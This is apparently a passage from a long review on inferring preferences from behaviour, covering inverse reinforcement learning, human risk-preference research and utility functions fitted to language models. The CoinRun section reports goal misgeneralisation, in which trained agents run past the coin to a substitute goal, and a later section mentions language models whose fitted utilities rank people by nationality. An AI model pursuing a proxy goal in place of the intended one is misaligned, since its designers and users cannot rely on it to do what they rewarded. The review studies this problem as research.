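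The theorem holds only if rewards can depend on where an action leads. If the observer instead assigns one reward to each action in each place, moving right earns 8 and the three columns become the same. But this description implies that the robot will keep moving right on the polished floor, which is wrong if the robot avoids water.

Direct comparisons can supply some of the missing information. Suppose a person repeatedly says which of two short stretches of behaviour is better, and errs more often when their total rewards are close, following the exponential model of noisy choice that the decoy effect contradicts. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited answers of this kind determine the reward of every transition that can actually happen, because the error rate shows how far apart the totals are. Error-free answers would reveal less, because they give only the order. In the grid, comparing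 the shelf with the puddle would be enough to distinguish A from B. But the proof requires the noise to follow the model exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real data rarely match such assumptions.

Sometimes the observer chooses a reward that captures the task in only one environment. *Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) takes an example from Michael Littman and colleagues in which an agent should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without first touching a bad state. Reaching the goal earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. When a certain transition has a probability of 0.1, any penalty greater than 0.16 for the bad state produces the right behaviour. When the probability is 0.3, the penalty must be greater than 0.48. An observer who inferred a penalty of 0.2 from the first environment would fit the behaviour there but mispredict it in the second. A penalty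 of 0.5 would work in both, but the agent's behaviour in the first environment gives the observer no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.2.

### An observer who can rearrange the world

An observer could not be sure beforehand what the robot would do on the polished floor, but watching what it does there can help the observer learn its rewards. Amin and Singh asked how much someone could learn about an agent's rewards by choosing a series of environments and seeing what the agent does in each.

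They set aside two ambiguities that no experiment can remove: a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour, and the choice of scale and zero point, which doesn't affect behaviour. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, and illustrate it with an agent that takes the shortest route through a maze to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y along the way. Moving the walls so that y is no longer on the route shows that the agent does value y. In another maze, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the discount factor γ were 0.8, y's reward would have to be more than roughly a fifth of x's, because seven extra steps shrink a reward to 0.8⁷, or 0.21, of its size.

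An experimenter with complete control over the dynamics can do this systematically. She pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent can either stay in its current state or move to that state's partner. Its choices show which state in each pair is more rewarding. She then pairs up the more rewarding states in a new environment and repeats the process, as in a knockout tournament, until only the most rewarding state remains. A similar tournament finds the least rewarding state.

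She then builds an environment in which the agent, in every state except the best and the worst, can either stay there for certain or take a gamble between those two. She adjusts the odds of each gamble from one environment to the next, each time halving the range in which that state's utility could lie. The same method gave the volunteer a utility of 0.7 for $50, but here she applies it to all the states at once. With d states and a permitted error of ε on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε). For 1,000 states and an error of a thousandth, about 30 are enough.

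One environment can be far less informative. Amin and Singh simulated a 10 × 10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried Ng and Russell's selection rule with many settings in 100 mazes, one maze at a time. Even the best combination of settings got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5 on average. They also offer a method for experimenters who can only move walls, which picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

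The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, including unfamiliar ones, so it must understand new dynamics immediately. The observer must see what it would do in every state. The reward must depend only on the state and stay the same across environments. This last assumption gives the observer much of what she needs to predict behaviour in new environments, because it rules out an agent like Ann, who values the same money differently in different weather, unless the observer has already listed "money in the rain" as a separate state.

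Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, and their experiment illustrates why. They had an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small mazes written as text. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer who assumes the model behaves optimally has to explain those moves by assigning a reward to the key. But the model may pick up keys because they usually matter in such puzzles, in which case the detours are mistakes.

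### Wants and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much harder it is to infer a utility function from behaviour when the observer cannot assume that the behaviour is optimal. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and confusion. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

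A woman drives to work every day along a slow coastal road. She may love the view and choose her route well. She may want to arrive as early as possible and wrongly believe that the coastal road is the fastest. She may even hate the sea and have a planner that reliably picks whatever she likes least. All three descriptions fit her driving. Any reward function fits any policy, because it can always be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy.

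More observation would not settle which reward function a person has. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Such an observer could already predict everything the person will do, but would still not know how to help them. An assistant that guessed the reward could do badly. Whatever policy it followed, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour would make its shortfall from the best achievable result at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible for any policy under any reward.

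For real observers, who have only a partial record, the split between wants and planning also affects predictions. Suppose the woman gets a navigation app that shows journey times. She will stay on the coastal road if she loves the view, but will probably switch if she took it because she was wrong about the fastest route. The app improves her planning without changing what she wants, so to predict her response, the observer needs to know which of the two explained her original choice.

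Preferring the simplest explanation, measured by program length, does not rule out useless ones. No planner and reward that fit the policy can be much shorter than the policy itself, because together they generate it. But a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero, is only a few lines longer than the policy. The same is true of a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward for following the policy. Both pairs are useless as explanations, yet they are about as short as any explanation can be.

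Favouring simple explanations doesn't even settle whether the woman likes the sea. For any planner and reward, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner minimise it instead of maximising it. The description becomes a few characters longer, but the behaviour stays the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the useless ones. A reasonable explanation has to say exactly how large each bias is and why, for instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to say which choices are biased, and people disagree about that, as they do about Allais's problem. If the policy doesn't settle these questions, the answers are extra information that makes the explanation longer. The rest of the argument depends on the programming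 language, since one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is very short. It holds for languages that, like ordinary ones, can express operations such as changing a sign in a few characters.

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a sensible want or an obvious error, and that they did not learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Any observer, human or machine, needs assumptions of this kind to infer a reward function from behaviour.

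de Font-Reaulx, who thinks an observer can work out some of a person's values from others, relies on one such assumption: that people value many things as means to other things. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. An observer who records only that being vaccinated has a high utility for her has left out the reason. Suppose the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 2%, and that avoiding flu is worth 50 to her. Then being vaccinated is worth 0.08 × 50 = 4, which is more than a sore arm that costs her 1. If a new strain means that the vaccine only cuts the risk to 9%, it is worth 0.5, and she will stay at home. The utility fitted to "being vaccinated" would predict another visit to the clinic.

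This is a gain, but it requires the observer to know what Miriam believes as well as what she does. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. The second explanation becomes more likely if the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies, but the observer can't learn that from this choice alone.

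### CoinRun

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent remains competent in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues published in 2019 to test how well trained agents handle levels they have not seen. The player starts at the left of each level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and pits. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right, against a wall.

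In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and it became good at the game. In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour, so the network's record fitted both goals equally well.

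Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A utility function that valued coins would have failed to predict this, just as "wants the green door" would fail to predict the behaviour of a robot that had learned to turn left.

"Go right" was only a guess, since the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end. So the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going.

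The network also had a second output, used in training to estimate how much reward the agent could still expect. These estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, before it went through, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. So the reward was for reaching the coin, the estimates were highest at the wall, and the agent tended to move right. In training, all three led to the same spot. An observer who had read the estimates directly from the network would still have mispredicted what the agent did at a wall it could pass through.

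Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity that Amin and Singh call experimental, but here the ambiguity affects the training as well as the observer. Something in the network or the training algorithm, other than the reward, must have favoured going right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback.

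In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Neither was obviously the intended goal. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. An observer could not have predicted this from the agent's behaviour before the test.

Knowing that the agent is pursuing some goal would not have helped much. Langosco and colleagues constructed paths in a simple grid and tested them with the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares a goal with a fixed rule as an explanation of behaviour. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path was goal-directed, both when the path led to the goal and when it led to the place where the goal used to be.

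When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and more variation reduced the misses further. An agent that always went right would have missed the coin in at most 2% of the training levels, so a small difference in score was enough to change what the agent learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same basic result. They also found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level could learn to reach coins anywhere in a level. Training therefore did not have to include all the coin positions used in the test, as long as the coin was not always at the end of the level.

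A little variety in training helped less in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. How much variety an agent needs therefore seems to depend on the task.

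Sometimes the substitute goal persists even though it doesn't match the reward perfectly in training. In one game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good habit. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

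Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how little the coin influenced an agent trained in the standard way. Over 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, their agent got it 59.1% of the time. A crude program that ignored the coin and kept moving or jumping to the right got it 55.5% of the time. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits, and they observed the agent jumping endlessly against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Without this comparison, a success rate of 59% might have suggested that the agent's goal was to get coins and that it was only moderately good at getting them.

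They then tried to repair the agent with a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, where some of them worked. The method used 50 of the new levels, without receiving any reward, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. An agent trained on the average of the two got the coin 65.4% of the time. When a person looked at a picture of a high-scoring moment for each candidate and picked the coin, the agent trained on that choice got it 71.7% of the time. That is still far from reliable, and the test covered only one game. The person's choice added information that the training levels lacked, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end in those levels.

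## Do utility functions fitted to people predict their choices elsewhere?

Economists usually estimate people's utility curves from small gambles, because large ones cost too much to offer. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Rabin, 2000) showed that, under expected utility theory, a sensible choice about a small bet can imply an absurd choice about a large one. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

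### Rabin's theorem

In the usual version of the theory, u measures the utility of a person's total wealth, w. Refusing the small bet implies

u(w + 110) − u(w) < u(w) − u(w − 100),

so the next $110 is worth less to her than the last $100. Rabin also assumes that no extra dollar is worth more than the one before it. The last $100 is then worth at most 100/110 of what the last $110 is worth, which gives

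u(w + 110) − u(w) < 10/11 × [u(w) − u(w − 110)].

The theorem follows from repeating this step. Each $110 band is worth less than 10/11 of the band below it, and because she would refuse the bet at any wealth, this holds for every band. If the last $110 she owns has a value of 1, the bands above it are worth less than 10/11, (10/11)², (10/11)³ and so on. These add up to 10, so no gain can be worth more than 10 to her. The bands below it are worth more than 1.1, 1.1² and so on. Losing nine bands, or $990, therefore takes away at least 1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁸ ≈ 13.6, which is more than any gain can make up for.

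Rabin's result does not require a person to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. He calculated that someone who has $290,000, and would refuse the small bet whenever she had less than $300,000, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining about $718,000.

The problem is worse for the volunteer who was indifferent between $50 and a 70% chance of $100. If $100 is worth 1 to her, her first $50 is worth 0.7 and her second is worth 0.3, or 3/7 as much. If she would give the same answer at any wealth, her third $50 is worth 3/7 of her second, and so on. No amount of money is then worth more than 1/(1 − 3/7) = 1.75 times her first $50, so she must prefer $50 for certain to a 57% chance of a billion dollars.

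Extrapolating from large bets to small ones fails too. A utility curve that predicts sensible choices about large bets is almost straight over a range of $100. With u(w) = ln(w), a common choice, a person refuses the small bet only if her total wealth is less than $1,100, but many people with far more refuse such bets.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that the problem arises only if utility depends on total wealth. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Schechter (2006) describes their alternative of defining utility over income. Refusing the small bet then implies only that u(110) + u(−100) is less than 2u(0), which implies nothing about the utility of losing $1,000. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows utility to be defined over income because it does not specify what the outcomes are.

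The reply avoids the absurd prediction by removing the link between small bets and large ones, so an observer who has seen only small bets can no longer predict much about large ones. It also makes utility depend on a starting point, as prospect theory does, and someone has to decide what counts as income. Schechter estimated risk aversion from an experiment in Paraguay, using survey data on participants' earnings. She measured it by η in the utility function z^(1−η)/(1−η), where η = 1 corresponds to the logarithm. Her estimate of η was about 2, an ordinary value, when she assumed that people had to spend their money straight away, but it was in the thousands under the more realistic assumption that they could save it.

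Giving up the independence axiom does not by itself remove the problem. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* extends Rabin's argument to many rival theories. Rabin suspected that people refuse the small bet out of loss aversion, judging it against what they have now instead of their lifetime wealth.

### One person, several attitudes to risk

A utility curve might still carry over between tasks with similar stakes. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 people six common tests of risk attitude, all for real money. In one test, each pump of a computer balloon adds to a person's winnings, but the person loses those winnings if the balloon bursts. In another, people turn over cards that bring gains or losses. Most of the others offer choices between lotteries.

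Pedroni and colleagues compared each person with someone who maximises average winnings. By this standard, nobody was risk-seeking in the balloon test, but 79% were in the card test. Only 13% of people fell into the same category in all six tests, compared with the 9% expected if the results were shuffled at random.

People's rank by boldness in one test only weakly predicted their rank in another. The correlations between ranks in different tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. Even at 0.34, one test accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks on another.

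Prospect theory's parameters were no more stable. Pedroni and colleagues estimated them separately in the card test and in two lottery tests. The median person weighted losses 1.36 and 1.64 times as heavily as gains in the lottery tests, but 0.43 times as heavily in the card test. If this person gave the two chances equal weight, they would refuse an even chance of winning or losing $10 under the lottery figures but accept it under the card figure. The utility curve also changed, so that doubling a prize raised its utility by about 80% in one of the lottery tests but by only 7% in the card test.

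Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used 39 measures from the same project. These included tests like these as well as questionnaires about people's willingness to take risks and how often they did risky things in everyday life. A later simulation study, *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, reports average correlations of 0.08 to 0.20 within each class of measure and 0.03 to 0.13 between classes.

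Frey and colleagues nevertheless found a general factor of risk preference, comparable to the general factor in intelligence tests. According to the project's page at the University of Basel, it accounts for 61% of the explained variance (the part of the differences between people that the statistical model captured). The factor was also stable over time. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a correlation of 0.85 between 109 participants' scores taken six months apart.

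This general factor offers little support for fitted utility curves, because it comes mainly from the questionnaires. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, said in an idw press release that the behavioural tests do not seem to assess risk preference across situations. The questionnaires can show that one person is bolder than another, but not what either would pay for a particular lottery. Economists need choices between gambles to estimate such amounts, but those choices give the least consistent results.

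Random error may explain some of the disagreement. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people. They estimated each type of measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability was 0.61 for questions about attitudes, 0.60 for reports of risky activities and 0.25 for behavioural tests. Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.25 can't be expected to correlate above 0.25, even if they measure the same trait.

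People may therefore be more consistent than Pedroni and colleagues' correlations suggest. But the overall results barely changed when the researchers corrected for measurement error, and random error alone would not explain why the same people became risk-seeking as a group in the card test. In any case, a forecaster cannot predict much about a person from a single noisy test result.

People's insurance choices are somewhat more consistent with each other. In 2012 Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues examined how much cover employees at Alcoa, an aluminium company, chose in five kinds of insurance, and how they invested their pension savings. Those who took more cover of one kind tended to take more of the others, but their insurance choices predicted their investments much less well. Einav and colleagues estimated that at most 30% of employees made choices consistent with a single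 attitude to risk across all six decisions.

Daniel Friedman, Mark Isaac, Duncan James and Shyam Sunder took a harsher view in their 2014 book, *Risky Curves*. They argue that a utility curve with enough free parameters will always fit the choices used to estimate it, but adds little to predictions of new ones. Researchers have tried for decades to find stable estimates, and the four ask "whether the failure to find stable results is the result". They prefer to explain caution by people's circumstances rather than by the shape of a curve.

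For example, a shopkeeper has exactly the $1,000 he owes on Friday, and will lose his shop if he cannot pay. He refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The following week, with the debt paid and some money in the till, he accepts the same bet. A utility curve fitted to his first answer would predict another refusal. Anyone who knew about the debt could have predicted both answers, but an observer has to find out about it first.

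### Predicting one group from another

The best evidence for fitted utility functions comes from predictions about groups. In the 2025 version of *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, the economist Isaiah Andrews and four colleagues collected 44 sets of answers, which they call domains, from 14 papers. In every domain, people had stated their certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes. The domains have different participants, and often different lotteries and other details. Thirty come from one study of 30 countries.

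The researchers compared economic models with two general-purpose machine-learning methods. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the top prize is above $20, and predicts the average answer for each group. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a lottery mainly from the answers for similar lotteries. Neither method contains a theory of choice. Every model, economic or machine-learning, made one set of predictions for all participants, not a separate set for each person.

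When the researchers trained and tested the models on different answers from the same domain, both machine-learning methods beat expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 domains, but by small margins. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then estimated each model in one domain and used it to predict the answers in another. They measured the error in these predictions, called transfer error, in dollars and as a multiple of the smallest error that any of the models had when fitted directly to the new domain. The second measure accounts for people's answers being harder to predict in some domains than in others.

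A single transfer might go well or badly by luck, so they tried every combination. With 44 domains there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to pick one for estimation and another for testing. For each model, they took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting errors as a forecast interval for the error in some future domain. The future domain is not among the 44, so the guarantee is a little weaker than 90%. With n domains, r of them used for estimation, the interval contains the future error with a probability of at least

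0.90 × (n − r)/(n + 1) = 0.90 × 43/45 = 0.86.

This guarantee assumes that the future domain is drawn in the same way as the others, but nothing about how the domains differ.

| Model | Average error within a domain (random forest = 1) | Error in a new domain, in dollars | Error in a new domain, as a multiple of the best fitted model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
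| Prospect theory, all four parameters | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Prospect theory, one weighting parameter and no utility curve | 1.12 | 2.50 to 15.83 | 1.03 to 2.54 |
| Random forest | 1 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

At the high end of the intervals, the machine-learning methods' errors in dollars are about twice those of the economic models. The intervals overlap, and the random forest predicted better than prospect theory in about 35% of the transfers. But its advantage in those transfers was usually small, while in the others its error could be up to 32.8 times as large as prospect theory's. The economic models are therefore safer for someone who has to rely on the predictions unchecked, though someone who can check them and discard bad ones might still prefer the forest.

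The result held under several changes to the method. One was to treat each of the 14 papers as a single domain, which matters because 30 of the original domains came from the same paper. Another was to estimate the models on three domains at a time. This narrowed the gap, so more varied data seem to help the machine-learning methods. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the economic models generalise more reliably in this application, not that machine learning is always worse at transfer. Wu, one of the team, is more cautious in his doctoral thesis, *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), and calls the evidence "suggestive".

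It is also evidence about a fairly narrow kind of transfer. The people and the lotteries changed, but the task was always to value a lottery with two prizes. Pedroni and colleagues changed the task and tried to predict individuals, and the fitted parameters failed. The two results are compatible, because a model can predict what a new group will typically pay for a lottery without predicting how a particular member will behave in a different task, such as pumping up a balloon.

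### Why a false theory can travel well

Overfitting by the machine-learning methods to the quirks of one group does not seem to explain this. Almost all the groups in the 30-country study valued the same 28 lotteries, so a forest that had learned the quirks of one country's participants should have predicted badly in another country. The errors in dollars were nearly the same for all the models.

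The researchers then regrouped the data so that each domain was a single lottery, with answers from every country. The domains now differed only in the lottery, since the same people appeared in each. The economic models outpredicted the machine-learning methods by even more than in the main comparison, so the machine-learning methods did worse because the lotteries were unfamiliar, not because the people were.

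An example based on one in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* shows why. People in one group value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A utility curve of u(z) = z^0.58 fits this answer, and so does a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. A third group is offered a 10% chance of $20 and otherwise $10, and values it at $11. The curve gives

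(0.1 × 20^0.58 + 0.9 × 10^0.58)^(1/0.58) ≈ $10.90,

but the tree still predicts $3, although nobody would value a lottery at less than its worst prize. The tree has no way of knowing that. A random forest has the same limitation on a larger scale. It can only average answers it has already seen, so if nobody in its training data valued a lottery above $20, it will never predict more than $20.

Three of the 44 domains used the same two prizes in every lottery and varied only the probabilities. When the training data came from one of these, the forest's error in the new domain was on average 5.47 times prospect theory's. In all other transfers, it was on average 1.43 times prospect theory's. These three domains account for much of the forest's poor record, but it also did worse than prospect theory on average without them.

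People's answers to Allais's questions contradict expected utility theory, and its errors within a domain are larger than those of a more flexible model. But many of its restrictions are true nearly everywhere. For example, a lottery's value lies between the values of its prizes, and it rises when a prize improves or the better prize becomes more likely. These restrictions also apply to lotteries outside the training data. The theory's false restrictions, such as taking every probability at face value, reduce its accuracy by about the same amount in each domain. If the true restrictions matter more in new domains than the false ones, expected utility predicts choices there better than the more flexible model does.

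A restrictive theory does not necessarily transfer well to new settings. A rule that values every lottery at $3 is as restrictive as a theory can be, but it transfers very badly. Prospect theory transfers well even though it rules out few patterns of answers to lotteries with two prizes. A restriction that is false in the new setting can also make predictions much worse. Rabin's absurd prediction, for example, comes from assuming that a single curve over total wealth governs bets of every size.

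The table also suggests that the utility curve contributed little to the predictions. One version of prospect theory has no curve, because it values $20 at exactly twice $10 and adjusts only the probabilities. Its worst errors in dollars were slightly smaller than those of the full theory, and it beat expected utility within domains. Expected utility did a little better on the relative measure, so the comparison does not rule out a role for the curve. But most of what carried over was the weighting of prizes by something like their probabilities. This result is consistent with Friedman and his co-authors' view of fitted curves.

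### Models learned from large datasets

The machine-learning methods above were trained on a few thousand answers from one domain. With far more data, they might learn the missing structure on their own. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published the largest experiment on risky choice up to then, in which people recruited online chose between gambles in nearly 10,000 problems. Earlier experiments had rarely used more than a few hundred problems.

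Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to fill in the theories' missing parts. In one version, they kept the expected utility formula but let a network learn any utility curve. In another, a network could also learn any weighting of probabilities. The least restricted network could evaluate a gamble differently depending on the gamble it was paired with. It predicted best once it had enough data, but the classical theories did better when data was limited.

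So even the best possible utility curve left a good deal unexplained. Peterson and colleagues then looked for a simpler model that kept most of the network's accuracy. They chose one with two utility curves and two weighting functions, and a network that sets how they are mixed for each pair of gambles. In this model the right utility curve depends on the problem, so an observer could not reuse one fitted curve across problems.

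In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues tested whether these lessons held for other data. They found that networks trained on the online choices did not transfer directly to earlier laboratory experiments, or the reverse. The online participants' choices were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was plainly better than the other. The researchers suspected extra noise, perhaps from less careful answers. When they added a model of such noise to a network trained on laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them. People who choose less carefully can therefore appear to have different preferences.

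Theory can also help when data are plentiful. In 2025, Ori Plonsky and colleagues reported a hybrid model, BEAST-GB, which gives a machine-learning algorithm both a description of the gambles and a psychological theory's predictions. It predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on the large datasets, and also predicted well in experiments it was not trained on. The theory has no utility curve. It assumes that people are drawn to the gamble with the better average payout but are also swayed by a few possible results they imagine.

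In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a model of human choice, in *Nature*. They made it by further training the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychological experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks that range from gambling to memory. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far. For participants left out of the training data, it predicted choices better than specialised models, including prospect theory, in nearly every experiment.

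Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks less like its training data. They changed the story in a familiar decision task, so that people travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. They added a third option to a task that had always had two. They also tried logical reasoning problems, a kind of task missing from the training data. Centaur predicted people's answers better than the original Llama in all three cases. These tests do measure transfer, but the first two changed familiar tasks only slightly, and the original Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of text about human behaviour.

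Critics have tested Centaur on tasks changed in ways that would matter to a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall lists of up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. It had learned to predict participants' responses without learning the limits of their memory. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to always choose one particular option. A person would follow the new instructions, but Centaur often kept predicting the answers people had given under the original ones. It may have relied more on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices than on the instructions.

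Sabrina Namazova and colleagues pointed to another difference between predicting and simulating. When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, it is given that person's first 49 choices. When they had it generate a whole session, basing each choice on its own earlier ones, its behaviour departed systematically from people's. Someone predicting behaviour in a new experiment does not yet have the participants' earlier choices, and so would have to rely on simulation, which Centaur does less well.

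## Utility functions fitted to language models: how well they fit and what they predict

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices. Other researchers treat language models as the choosers and estimate utility functions from the models' answers. Some of these utility functions look alarming because they rank people of some nationalities above others. A model may not act on such a ranking, because utilities fitted to its answers may not transfer to other situations.

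### Estimating a model's utilities

The best-known method comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They showed language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 510 in 30 categories, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and made each model choose which state of the world it would prefer. Here, "prefers" means only that the model tends to choose that outcome.

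A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, or when the two options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a model of noisy choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in the 1920s. In a Thurstonian model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), following a bell curve with variance σ²(x). The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

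P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below z. If two outcomes each have a variance of 0.5 and their averages are 0.8 apart, the chooser picks the better one 79% of the time. If the averages are 1.6 apart, this rises to about 95%.

Researchers find the averages and variances that make the recorded choices most probable, leaving some pairs out of the estimation. They test the result by its held-out accuracy, the share of the left-out pairs in which the language model chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility.

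The volunteer's utility of 0.7 for $50 came from a lottery. In a Thurstonian model, the distances between utilities come instead from how reliably the chooser picks one outcome over another, so a language model that merely answered more consistently would appear to have stronger preferences. Mazeika and colleagues separately checked whether language models valued lotteries as expected utility theory requires. They reported that preferences became more coherent and decisive as models became more capable, and argued that values emerge as models grow.

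Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied the same method to seven recent models. Their outcomes included saving various numbers of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals, and enacting political policies. They held out 5% of the possible pairs in each of these four domains. Accuracy on these pairs averaged 0.944 and was never lower than 0.889.

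That is a very good fit, but it is easier to achieve than it sounds. Each domain had 136 to 168 outcomes, and a typical fit used about 4,500 pairs, so each outcome appeared in roughly 60 comparisons. The held-out pairs were new combinations of outcomes already used in the fit, and many were probably easy to predict. In the religion domain, where accuracy was highest, every model's top three outcomes involved saving 1,000 people and its bottom three involved saving one. Always picking the larger number would have predicted many of the choices correctly without any information about how the model valued different religions.

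### Strengthening one feature of an outcome

Someone who prefers a basic kayak to a month of free coffee should also prefer a better kayak to the coffee. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether language models' choices follow this pattern. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing only one valued feature. This gave each outcome a seven-tier "ladder" with the original in the middle.

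A badly written ladder could make a consistent model look inconsistent, so people reviewed the ladders and had 35 revised. Another model, GPT-5.5, then compared the tiers in pairs, checked for steps where the higher tier was not clearly better, and ranked all seven tiers together. 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

The researchers compared every tier with the same 30 outside statements, asking each question 10 times in each order. For one ladder and one statement, this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, where p₁ is how often the model chose the weakest version over the statement. The curve is monotone if the win rate never falls from one tier to the next:

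p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage of those curves that are monotone. The table also shows how many curves had a statistically significant trend across the tiers. "Reasoning" means the model works through the question in writing before it answers.

| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Significant trend, reasoning off | Significant trend, reasoning on |
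|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
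| GLM-4.5 base, before any training as an assistant | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

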